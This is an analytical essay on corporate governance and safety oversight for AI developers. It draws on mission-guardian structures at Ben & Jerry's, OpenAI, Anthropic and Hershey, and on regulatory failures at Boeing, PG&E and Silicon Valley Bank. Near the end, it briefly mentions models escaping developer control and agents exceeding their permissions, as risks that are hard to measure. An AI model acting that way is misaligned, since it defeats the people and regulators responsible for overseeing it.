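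Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. The directors are mostly new, staff could take a cancelled project to a rival, and several rivals are now so advanced that holding OpenAI back would protect the public less. They worry more about future directors, whom nobody can foresee, because the first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's also caused no public conflict. Fried also told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if the structure lowered the price investors would pay for its shares.

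They considered Anthropic safer for investors. Its trust may take profit into account, and when they wrote in May 2026, some board decisions could require 61% of the directors, more than the 57% made up by the trust's four appointees. Above all, they believed that a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust, and they expected the threat of this "kill switch", as they called it, to restrain the trustees.

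### How far the argument holds

Fried and Reiter's argument rests on three companies, only two of which had a crisis. Ben & Jerry's ran for 21 years before its public conflict, OpenAI ran for four years after taking investors before its own, and Anthropic has had its trust for more than three years without a crisis. Two crises in nearly three decades of combined operation show that the danger is real, but they are too few to estimate how often it will occur. Fried also disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

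Unilever's losses are hard to attribute to the boycott. Its shares fell by as much as 6% in July 2021, erasing almost $10 billion in value, but in the same week it reported disappointing results and warned that commodity prices were cutting into its profits. Gioino cites a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That period includes January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's failed attempt to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK. Fried and Reiter list the chief executive's departure among the consequences of the boycott, but a Reuters headline that they cite attributes it to the "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor.

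The boycott could still have been costly relative to the size of Ben & Jerry's. If it caused only 5% of the $10 billion fall, Unilever's shareholders lost $500 million, more than Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The states' sales probably mattered less, since other investors bought the shares and $1 billion was under 1% of Unilever's market value.

The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is largely right about sales, because Zinger started with a licence that would expire and ended with permanent rights. But he lost the English trademark, and the directors obtained money for causes they supported. They also failed partly because they had too little power. They could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever controlled the staff, the website and the money, and it overrode them within a year. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors need a way to remove directors who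 guard a mission, but someone who wanted such directors to succeed could conclude that they need clearer powers.

Nobody can know what would have happened at OpenAI if the board had kept Altman. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and Murati signed the staff letter demanding his return. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that safety may not have been the board's motive. The company's value has since risen many times over, so the harm that investors risked in 2023 did not happen.

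Fried and Reiter's argument about Anthropic no longer fits its share structure. They expected new share sales to dilute the founders' holdings, making it easier for investors to end the trust. Since the listing, however, any one founder has been able to stop investors from ending it. The trustees should therefore be less afraid of investors than Fried and Reiter predicted. They are still unlikely to cause a crisis like the one at Ben & Jerry's, because they can be sure of choosing only a minority of the directors.

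### Hershey and the attorney general

Milton Hershey gave most of his chocolate company to a trust that runs a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust owned just under a third of the company's shares but had about three-quarters of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in this stock, so in July the trustees explored selling the company to spread its investments. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news.

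Workers and townspeople feared that a buyer would close the local factories. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general and a candidate for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. His legal authority came from his duty to protect the charity, but he argued mainly that the sale would harm the community. A judge temporarily blocked a sale in early September. Two weeks later, the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, and the share price fell to $65.

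Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured the cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). They used an event study, which estimates how a share normally moves with the market and treats the rest of its movement on the day of an announcement as the effect of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. If α is zero and β is 0.5, a share that rises 25.5% on a day when the market rises 1% has an abnormal return of 25%.

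Klick and Sitkoff found an abnormal return of over 25% when the trustees announced the planned sale and a loss of nearly 12% when they abandoned it. They estimated that the official responsible for protecting the charitable trust cost shareholders about $2.7 billion by blocking the sale, including roughly $850 million lost by the trust itself.

The study is strong evidence of what shareholders lost, but an event study does not measure losses to anyone else. If Wrigley had planned to save money by closing factories, part of the shareholders' gain would have been the workers' loss. Klick and Sitkoff's conclusion that the intervention made society as a whole worse off is therefore less certain than the loss to the trust. The later rise in Hershey's share price does not settle whether the intervention did harm either. In 2016 Mondelez offered more than three times the 2002 price, after allowing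 for a share split, but the trustees could have earned a good return on other shares too.

Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey from their count of companies with mission guardians. They say the trust needs the company to make money, which aligns it with other shareholders and removes the possibility of a severe conflict. The events of 2002 count against that, since investors other than the trust lost roughly $1.85 billion of the $2.7 billion. Those investors wanted a sale, and at first the trustees did too, but the charity's supervisor did not.

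OpenAI's investors face a similar possibility, because two elected attorneys general supervise the foundation that controls the business. An attorney general could use that authority to protect the public from a dangerous model, or use charity supervision as a pretext for protecting local jobs. Anthropic's investors do not face this risk, because the company's trust is not a charity.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces a board

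The Danish company Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. A foundation that pays for research and humanitarian work owns about 28% of the company and has about 77% of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation owns a similar share of OpenAI, 26%, and its votes also far exceed its financial stake. Danish law also gives Novo Nordisk's employees the right to elect some of its directors.

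In 2025 the company lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its share price fell by more than half from its peak. The chief executive left under pressure. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced they would leave because they disagreed with the foundation about how quickly to change the board. The board wanted to add some new members and keep some experienced ones, while the foundation wanted a more thorough change. On 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had previously run the company for 16 years. Some large investors objected, but the foundation had enough votes to win without them.

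A foundation can therefore replace most of a large company's board in under a month. Novo Nordisk's foundation did so because it wanted the company to be more competitive, not because managers had neglected the foundation's charitable aims. This supports Fried and Reiter's view that the foundation's interests closely match investors', since it depends on the company's profits to fund its work.

They think the Novo Nordisk case tells OpenAI's investors little, because the OpenAI Foundation's only goal is to make AI benefit humanity. They probably overstate the difference between the two foundations. Like Novo Nordisk's foundation, OpenAI's pays for its grants largely from its stake in the business, and it could come to replace directors more readily for falling behind a rival than for neglecting safety. That would reassure investors but disappoint the attorneys general who insisted that the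 foundation control the company.

### Directors named by the president

The US government has sometimes appointed directors to the boards of private companies. These directors were always a minority, so they could not win a vote without support from other directors.

| Company | Directors the president appointed | Information they received | To whom they owed loyalty | Whether they changed a decision |
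| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second Bank of the United States (1816–1836) | 5 of 25 | Limited, because the bank kept them off its main lending committee | Disputed | Not at the bank, but their report influenced the president |
| Comsat (from the 1960s) | 3 of 15 | The same as other directors, without a staff of their own | Not specified in the law | No well-known case |
| Fannie Mae (1968–2008) | 5 of 15, later 5 of 18 | The same as other directors | The company and its shareholders, as for other directors | No well-known case |

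The Second Bank held the government's money and was by far the largest bank in the country. The government owned a fifth of its shares. President Andrew Jackson wanted to end its privileges, and in 1833 several of the government's directors reported to him on its conduct. They wrote that a small committee, to which they did not belong, made many of the important loans. They also found that the bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, had spent about $80,000 on printing, some of it to win public support for the bank, without properly accounting for it to the board.

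The government directors believed that they represented the public and should tell the president what they learned. Biddle's majority answered that every director had the same duties and that these men had acted as informers. Jackson used their report to justify moving the government's deposits to other banks, and the Senate, where the bank had many allies, refused to confirm four of them for another term. The government directors could not change the bank's lending. Their influence came entirely from reporting to someone outside the bank, and Jackson had wanted to act against it before he read their report.

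Congress tried to solve the information problem when it chartered the Union Pacific railroad. An 1864 law gave the government five of the railroad's 20 directors, put at least one of them on every standing committee and had them report to the secretary of the interior. Insiders still overcharged the railroad through a construction company they owned, Crédit Mobilier, and gave members of Congress cheap shares in it. The government directors did not have enough votes to stop the fraud, and their committee seats did not guarantee that officials would act on a warning.

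Comsat was a private company that Congress created in 1962 to run communications satellites. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six directors, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three. His first choices included George Meany, the leader of the country's largest union federation, and Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors. Herman Schwartz examined the appointed directors' position in *Governmentally Appointed Directors in a Private Corporation*, a 1965 *Harvard Law Review* article. The law gave them no guidance on what to do if the company's interests conflicted with the public's. A union leader and the head of a car company might have understood the public interest differently, and the government gave neither of them instructions that would settle the question.

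At Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, directors appointed by the president had the same duty to the company as the other directors, and the company paid them partly in shares. This made it clearer whom they served, but it made the appointments less useful. They sat on the board during years when, according to Fannie Mae's regulator, managers manipulated the accounts to earn bonuses. Fannie Mae paid a $400 million penalty in 2006. By then, George W. Bush's administration had stopped filling the presidential seats, and Congress abolished them in 2008, the year the government took control of the company.

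OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California avoids some of these weaknesses by specifying what directors must put first on safety questions and what the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may see. The committee can also halt a release without winning a vote on the business's board, a power that none of the president's appointees had. However, Kolter reports mostly to the business's own directors, whereas the government's directors at the Second Bank reported to a president who had his own reasons to act on what they told him.

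### A veto without ownership

A government can also take a special share, often called a golden share, which lets it block certain decisions while owning little or none of the company. Chinese state investors have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of large internet companies. In April 2020, one of them bought 1% of a unit of the social network Weibo. A year later, a similar investor, whose owners included a fund linked to China's internet regulator, bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops the Doubao AI models. Each purchase gave the investor the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

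The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a fund linked to the regulator had also taken 1% of a subsidiary of Alibaba. Such shares reportedly give the state a say over content and some senior appointments. It is hard to know how much power they add, because the regulator can already order an app's removal or refuse to register an algorithm. But a director can learn about a plan before the company carries it out, and object while it is still easy to change.

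The United States government took a special share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.9 billion. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the president appoint one director and block some decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, cutting $11 billion of promised investment, and closing certain plants before agreed dates. Donald Trump holds these powers while he is president, and then they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

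The first test came within three months, when U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois, though it said it would keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that the government would use its veto, according to The Wall Street Journal, and the company reversed the decision. Like the independent board that objected to closing the Waterbury factory, the government got its way without a formal vote or a lawsuit. Unlike the president's appointees at Comsat or Fannie Mae, it did not have to persuade a majority of directors.

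A government could hold such a share in an AI company and use it to block the release of a dangerous model. Officials would need to know the model's test results to decide whether to use their veto, whereas plant closures are easy to list in advance and hard to hide. Officials might also want something other than safety. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded fewer limits on its use of Anthropic's models. A share like the one in U.S. Steel could not have forced Anthropic to agree, because it only blocks decisions. But if the share had covered changes to Anthropic's usage rules, the government could have vetoed any new limit.

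## What happened in older companies with private owners and a safety regulator?

Aircraft makers, electric utilities and banks have worked under government supervision for decades. Investors choose these companies' directors, and the regulator has no seat on the board. After an accident, investigators can often trace who knew about the danger and whom they told. At Boeing, the California utility PG&E and Silicon Valley Bank, people inside the company or the regulator saw signs of trouble, but nobody with enough power acted in time.

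### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor had incorrectly measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before anyone can sell it in the United States, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA as "authorised representatives" while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

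The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation was meant for familiar, low-risk designs, but the FAA also handed over responsibility for safety documents about MCAS that it had originally kept.

An earlier reform had made it harder for the representatives to speak to the FAA. Before 2009, many of them dealt regularly with a named FAA official. Under the new system, Boeing appointed the representatives and its managers relayed their concerns to the FAA. The FAA had wanted fewer routine questions from Boeing, but the change also removed a direct source of warnings.

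The committee found three warnings about MCAS that apparently never reached the FAA:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test.
- In 2013, a representative agreed to Boeing's plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because doing so could have led to closer scrutiny and more pilot training.
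- In 2016, a representative asked colleagues whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what a faulty sensor would do to it. These were the problems that later caused the crashes.

The representatives may not have broken any rule, because the FAA did not require them to report everything they knew about a danger. They had to check whether the design complied with FAA regulations, and both Boeing and the FAA later maintained that it did.

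Boeing had evidence from a November 2016 survey that its representatives were under pressure. Of the more than 520 who replied, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When members of Congress asked about the survey, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg said that 97% of employees understood how to report such pressure, which did not address the worry about consequences.

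FAA staff had similar complaints about their own managers. In a later FAA survey, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not act on safety concerns. Only a quarter of the staff replied, so the figure may exaggerate how common this view was. But the committee also found cases where FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection applies more to the report's conclusions about Boeing's culture than to the staffing numbers and the survey, which come from official reviews and Boeing's own documents. The Justice Department assigned blame more narrowly. In a 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but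 prosecutors said senior managers had not facilitated the deception.

In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on a notice that told pilots how to respond. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and others had done so.

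### What Boeing's board had not monitored

In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff and late parts were causing mistakes, and recommended stopping the production line. Boeing did not slow the line. Pierson retired that August, and after the first crash he wrote to Muilenburg and then to the company's lawyers. On 19 February 2019 he sent a letter to every member of Boeing's board. He had received no reply when the second plane crashed 19 days later.

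Pierson's letters show that a serious complaint could reach every director without getting a response. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, so the letters do not show that a reply could have prevented the second one.

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for breaching their duty of oversight. On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery let the main claims go ahead. *Boeing* (2021), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places the ruling in a series of Delaware product-safety cases in which outside directors faced possible personal liability.

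Zurn was deciding whether the case could continue, so she assumed that the shareholders' account was true. They had obtained board records, which supported four main allegations:

1. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial risk.
2. The board did not regularly set aside time to discuss aircraft safety.
3. No rule required managers to report safety problems to the board, and the reports that they chose to give dealt mostly with production and the business.
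4. The board had no way of receiving employees' safety complaints.

Zurn held that the FAA's approval of the plane did not excuse the directors, because complying with the agency's rules was not the same as having a system for the board itself to monitor safety. She also found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors ignored the warning of the first crash. Several weeks after the crash, Muilenburg invited them to an optional telephone briefing.

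The directors settled in November 2021 without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, a little over 1% of the roughly $20 billion that the grounding had cost the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation safety, appoint an ombudsman to hear concerns from authorised representatives, and keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate. The board had already created a safety committee in 2019.

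Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020. It gave the FAA a say in who could represent it, prohibited companies from interfering with those representatives' work, and protected the representatives' right to speak to the agency directly.

These reforms did not prevent another serious failure. In January 2024, a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA then limited production of the plane to 38 a month. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing and ineffective oversight by the FAA.

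### PG&E's pipeline and power lines

PG&E supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. Investors own it, but the California Public Utilities Commission sets its rates and supervises its safety. On 9 September 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes.

The pipe had a defective weld along its length. PG&E's records described it as seamless, so the engineers who chose which pipes to inspect for bad welds had no reason to pick this one. The records would also have misled directors and regulators who relied on them. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised the commission for failing to detect the weaknesses in the company's inspection programme. An audit for the commission later found that PG&E had collected more than $100 million from customers for gas safety and operations and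 spent it on other things.

The company and its regulator were also too close. In 2014, PG&E disclosed emails in which its executives privately lobbied commission officials over which judge would hear one of its cases. PG&E dismissed three executives.

In 2016, a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the investigation. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $3 million and five years' probation. The commission had already imposed penalties of $1.6 billion and required the company to spend about half of that on making its pipelines safer.

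PG&E was still on probation when one of its power lines started the Camp Fire on 8 November 2018. A worn, nearly century-old metal hook on a transmission tower broke and dropped a live wire. The fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. Investigators for the commission found that nobody had climbed the tower to inspect it since at least 2001, although a climber could have seen the wear. In this case, no manager held back a warning, because the company had not looked for the problem.

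PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims of about $30 billion from several years of fires. In June 2020, it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The fine was about $3.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge any individual.

Shareholders lost much more in the bankruptcy than they had from the criminal cases, but they did not lose everything. PG&E kept operating throughout because its customers had no other supplier. Victims received part of their compensation in PG&E stock, so they needed the share price to rise.

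### California's conditions on directors and pay

In July 2019, California passed Assembly Bill 1054, which offered the state's large utilities financial protection if they met conditions on how they governed themselves. To receive an annual safety certification, a utility needs:

- an approved plan for preventing wildfires;
- a board safety committee whose members have relevant experience;
- an executive pay scheme that puts safety first and takes account of how well the company performs on it;
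- board-level reporting to the state on safety.

The certification is valuable to investors. If a certified utility starts a fire, the commission presumes that the utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. The law also limits how much shareholders must repay a state fund that covers fire claims. A utility with a weak safety committee therefore risks losing money even if it never has an accident.

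The commission added conditions in May 2020, when it approved PG&E's plan to leave bankruptcy. The company replaced 11 of its 14 directors, and the new directors had to meet standards of expertise in areas such as safety and utility operations. The commission also created six steps of increasing supervision, the last of which is a review of whether PG&E should keep its licence.

PG&E reached the first step in April 2021. In 2020 it had met its overall target for clearing trees along its power lines, but it did less than 5% of this work on the 20 lines it considered most dangerous. Miles of cleared line were easy to count, and the target did not require the company to start where a fire was most likely.

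The new board did not bring quick improvement. PG&E equipment started the Zogg Fire in September 2020, which killed four people, and the Dixie Fire in July 2021, which burned nearly a million acres. William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised the company's five-year probation, counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during that period. When the probation ended in January 2022, he called PG&E "a continuing menace to California". Two months later, the state auditor criticised the agency that issues the certifications because it had approved fire plans with serious deficiencies.

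PG&E has since adjusted its power lines to shut off within a tenth of a second when something touches them. It reported that in 2022, ignitions on these lines in high-risk areas were 68% below the 2018–2020 average. A study by the economists Cody Warner, Duncan Callaway and Meredith Fowlie also found a large reduction. However, the faster shutoffs caused more frequent power cuts for customers.

It is unclear how much the governance reforms helped. PG&E introduced the settings in late July 2021, more than a year after it replaced its directors and about two weeks after the Dixie Fire began. The new directors and pay rules may have made managers more willing to accept the power cuts, but the threat of another bankruptcy could have done the same.

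### Bank examiners who did not insist

Government examiners work with large American banks all year, often in the banks' offices. They can read internal documents, question staff and order changes. No AI regulator has comparable access to a developer.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its examiners had not done more to prevent it. Beim and a small team of the bank's staff interviewed about two dozen people there and reported in 2009. They found that the examiners often had the necessary information but did not press the banks to act on it. Employees feared contradicting their bosses, and managers wanted consensus, which took time and weakened the message. Some examiners also deferred to the bankers they supervised, and one person told Beim's team that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the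 capture set in."

The report relies on a few interviews at one institution, and people who have just lived through a disaster may be too sure of what caused it. But it identifies a danger in examiners' daily contact with bankers. Examiners need the bankers' cooperation and come to share their assumptions.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose.

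Michael Barr, who was then in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, published a review seven weeks later. He found failures at each stage:

| Stage | What Barr found |
| --- | --- |
| Managers | When the bank's own model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, they changed its assumptions |
| The board | It did not get adequate information about the risks or hold managers to account for them; executives' pay depended on short-term profit |
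| Examiners | They were slow to see how serious the problems were as the bank grew |
| The Federal Reserve | The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, but officials had not forced it to fix them |

The warnings reached both the board and the regulator, unlike those about MCAS, but neither imposed a consequence that the managers had to take seriously. Examiners rated the bank's governance as deficient in 2022 and began preparing a formal enforcement agreement, but the bank collapsed before they finished it.

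Barr partly blamed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and a policy change that made examiners less assertive. Randal Quarles, who had led supervision when the policy changed, disputed this and said the review offered no evidence for it. They agreed that the bank had managed a familiar risk badly.

### How owners change the effect of a rule

Two studies of banks suggest that a company would be less safe if its shareholders had more power over its managers, although these cases might seem to show the opposite.

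Luc Laeven and Ross Levine, in *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (2009), studied nearly 300 banks in 48 countries. They recorded whether each bank had a large shareholder, and how big a claim that person had on its profits. They then compared this with the bank's stability and the strictness of national rules. Their measure of stability was the z-score:

z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of the return on assets

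A bank's z-score is the number of standard deviations its return would have to fall below its average to use up all its equity. A bank with an average return of 1%, equity of 9% and a standard deviation of 2% has a z-score of 5. If the standard deviation doubles to 4%, the z-score falls to 2.5.

Laeven and Levine found that banks with powerful owners took more risk. Their study suggests that requiring a bank to hold more equity can make it safer where no single shareholder dominates, but stricter rules were associated with more risk where there was a large owner. They argue that large owners push the bank into riskier investments to make up for what they lose under the rules. Managers without a powerful owner have less reason to do this, because they could lose their jobs if the bank failed.

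The study compares different banks at one point in time, so it cannot prove that the owners caused the difference. Countries with strict rules may have adopted them because their banks were already risky. The study still gives a reason to expect that the same safety law will affect SpaceX, which has a single dominant owner, differently from a company with many small owners.

In *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012), Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared the share returns of large banks around the world between July 2007 and December 2008. They rated how shareholder-friendly each bank's board was by common standards of good governance, such as the independence of its directors. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had significantly lower returns. These banks had not been less risky before the crisis, and they cut their lending more.

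These boards may have chosen risks that looked good for shareholders at the time but turned out badly, and Beltratti and Stulz did not conclude that they were careless. Banks that had relied less on borrowed money did better, as did banks in countries that restricted the kinds of business they could do. Most other differences in national regulation had no clear connection with performance.

Both studies are evidence against using ordinary shareholder rights as a substitute for safety rules. However, neither measured harm to the public directly, and banks differ from AI developers because deposit insurance protects many of the banks' creditors.

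### Tarullo's proposal for bank directors

Daniel Tarullo, a governor of the Federal Reserve, drew a similar conclusion in a June 2014 speech, *Corporate Governance and Prudential Regulation*. He argued that directors who serve shareholders faithfully will allow more risk than the public would want, and that regulators cannot foresee every risk they might need to forbid. He suggested that lawmakers might change the fiduciary duties of directors at regulated financial firms to reflect "regulatory objectives".

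Directors would then have to consider the stability of the financial system even when no specific rule applied, and courts could enforce this duty. In the earlier example of an AI release, the directors would compare the $10 billion cost of delay with society's expected loss of $25 billion, rather than with the shareholders' expected loss of $5 billion.

Armour and Gordon's proposal, published the same year, would have made bank directors liable for losses caused by carelessness at their own bank. Tarullo's proposal was broader because it concerned harm to others, but he offered it tentatively and did not draft a law. American legislators have not adopted it.

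Critics of such a duty can object that directors of one bank know little about how its failure would affect others, so they may not be able to judge what financial stability requires. A judge would have the same difficulty and might also be tempted to rely on hindsight. Capable people might refuse to serve as directors if the duty carried a real threat of damages. The duty might change very little, however, if courts deferred to directors' business decisions as they usually do.

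Enforcement is a more basic problem, because shareholders have little reason to sue over a decision that made them money at the public's expense. A regulator could sue instead, but it could also write a clear rule or issue an order without waiting for a court to interpret a vague duty. Tarullo himself thought supervisors were already giving boards too many tasks, and directors should concentrate on the most important ones.

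His best answer to the critics is that a duty covers dangers that no rule covers yet. That advantage is larger in AI than in banking, because AI regulators have fewer specific rules. OpenAI has agreed to a stronger duty, which requires its directors to consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security. California's attorney general can enforce the agreement, so this duty does not depend on shareholders suing.

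### What carries over to AI companies

The three industries share some weaknesses with AI development, but their regulators also have tools that AI regulators lack.

| Feature | Aircraft, utilities and banks | AI developers (December 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of safety evidence | Largely the company's own staff and records | The same, with outside audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Agreed measures of safety | Failure rates, ignitions, equity and cash reserves | Tests that differ between companies and change often |
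| Accident record | Decades of flights, fires and bank failures | A few years, with no disaster on the scale that the laws address |
| Permission to operate | Aircraft certificate, utility licence or bank charter | No general licence in the United States; the European Commission can restrict a model |
| Inspectors inside the company | Resident examiners at large banks | Voluntary evaluators whom the company invites |

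The dependence on company staff applies most directly to AI companies. An engineer who tests a model for dangerous abilities is in much the same position as Boeing's authorised representatives, since the developer decides her pay and promotion. California's SB 53 improves on Boeing's arrangements in one respect, because it requires large developers to give directors employees' reports of danger every quarter, whereas Pierson had to write to the directors himself. But the 31 warnings Silicon Valley Bank received suggest that such reports also need a deadline for action and a penalty for missing it.

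The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could become deferential in the way Beim described, and they would have less power than bank examiners to resist it. Rotating them between companies might help, and a rule that lets them report disagreements to someone outside might too.

The ways older industries measure safety are hard to apply to AI. An aircraft engineer can estimate how often a sensor will fail and design a backup. A bank examiner can calculate how much equity a bank would have left after a fall in bond prices. No comparable calculation shows how likely a new model is to escape its developer's control. California ties utility executives' pay to safety, but a similar law for AI companies would have to rely on weaker measures. Managers could meet a target for the number of tests completed without testing for the most dangerous abilities, much as PG&E cleared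 trees without putting the most dangerous ones first.

A short accident record makes the problem worse. If a million flights pass without a crash, engineers can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below about 3 in a million per flight. If ten model releases pass without a disaster, the same calculation shows only that the chance is below about 26% per release:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

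Even this assumes that each release carries the same risk, but new models have new abilities. PG&E could show an improvement within two years because its equipment starts many small fires. AI companies could similarly count lesser incidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions, if they agreed on what to count and reported every incident.

The power to withdraw a licence changed companies' behaviour where regulators could use it without doing too much harm. The FAA kept the 737 MAX out of service in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing had to redesign the plane's MCAS flight-control software before it could fly again. California could not realistically shut down PG&E, because homes and hospitals needed its electricity. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank within a day of the run, too late to prevent the damage.

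A regulator could most easily enforce a licence for AI models before a release, when nobody depends on the product. If hospitals and payment systems relied on a model, withdrawing it would be more like closing a utility, although some could switch to an older version or a rival. If the developer has let the public download the model, no regulator can recall every copy.
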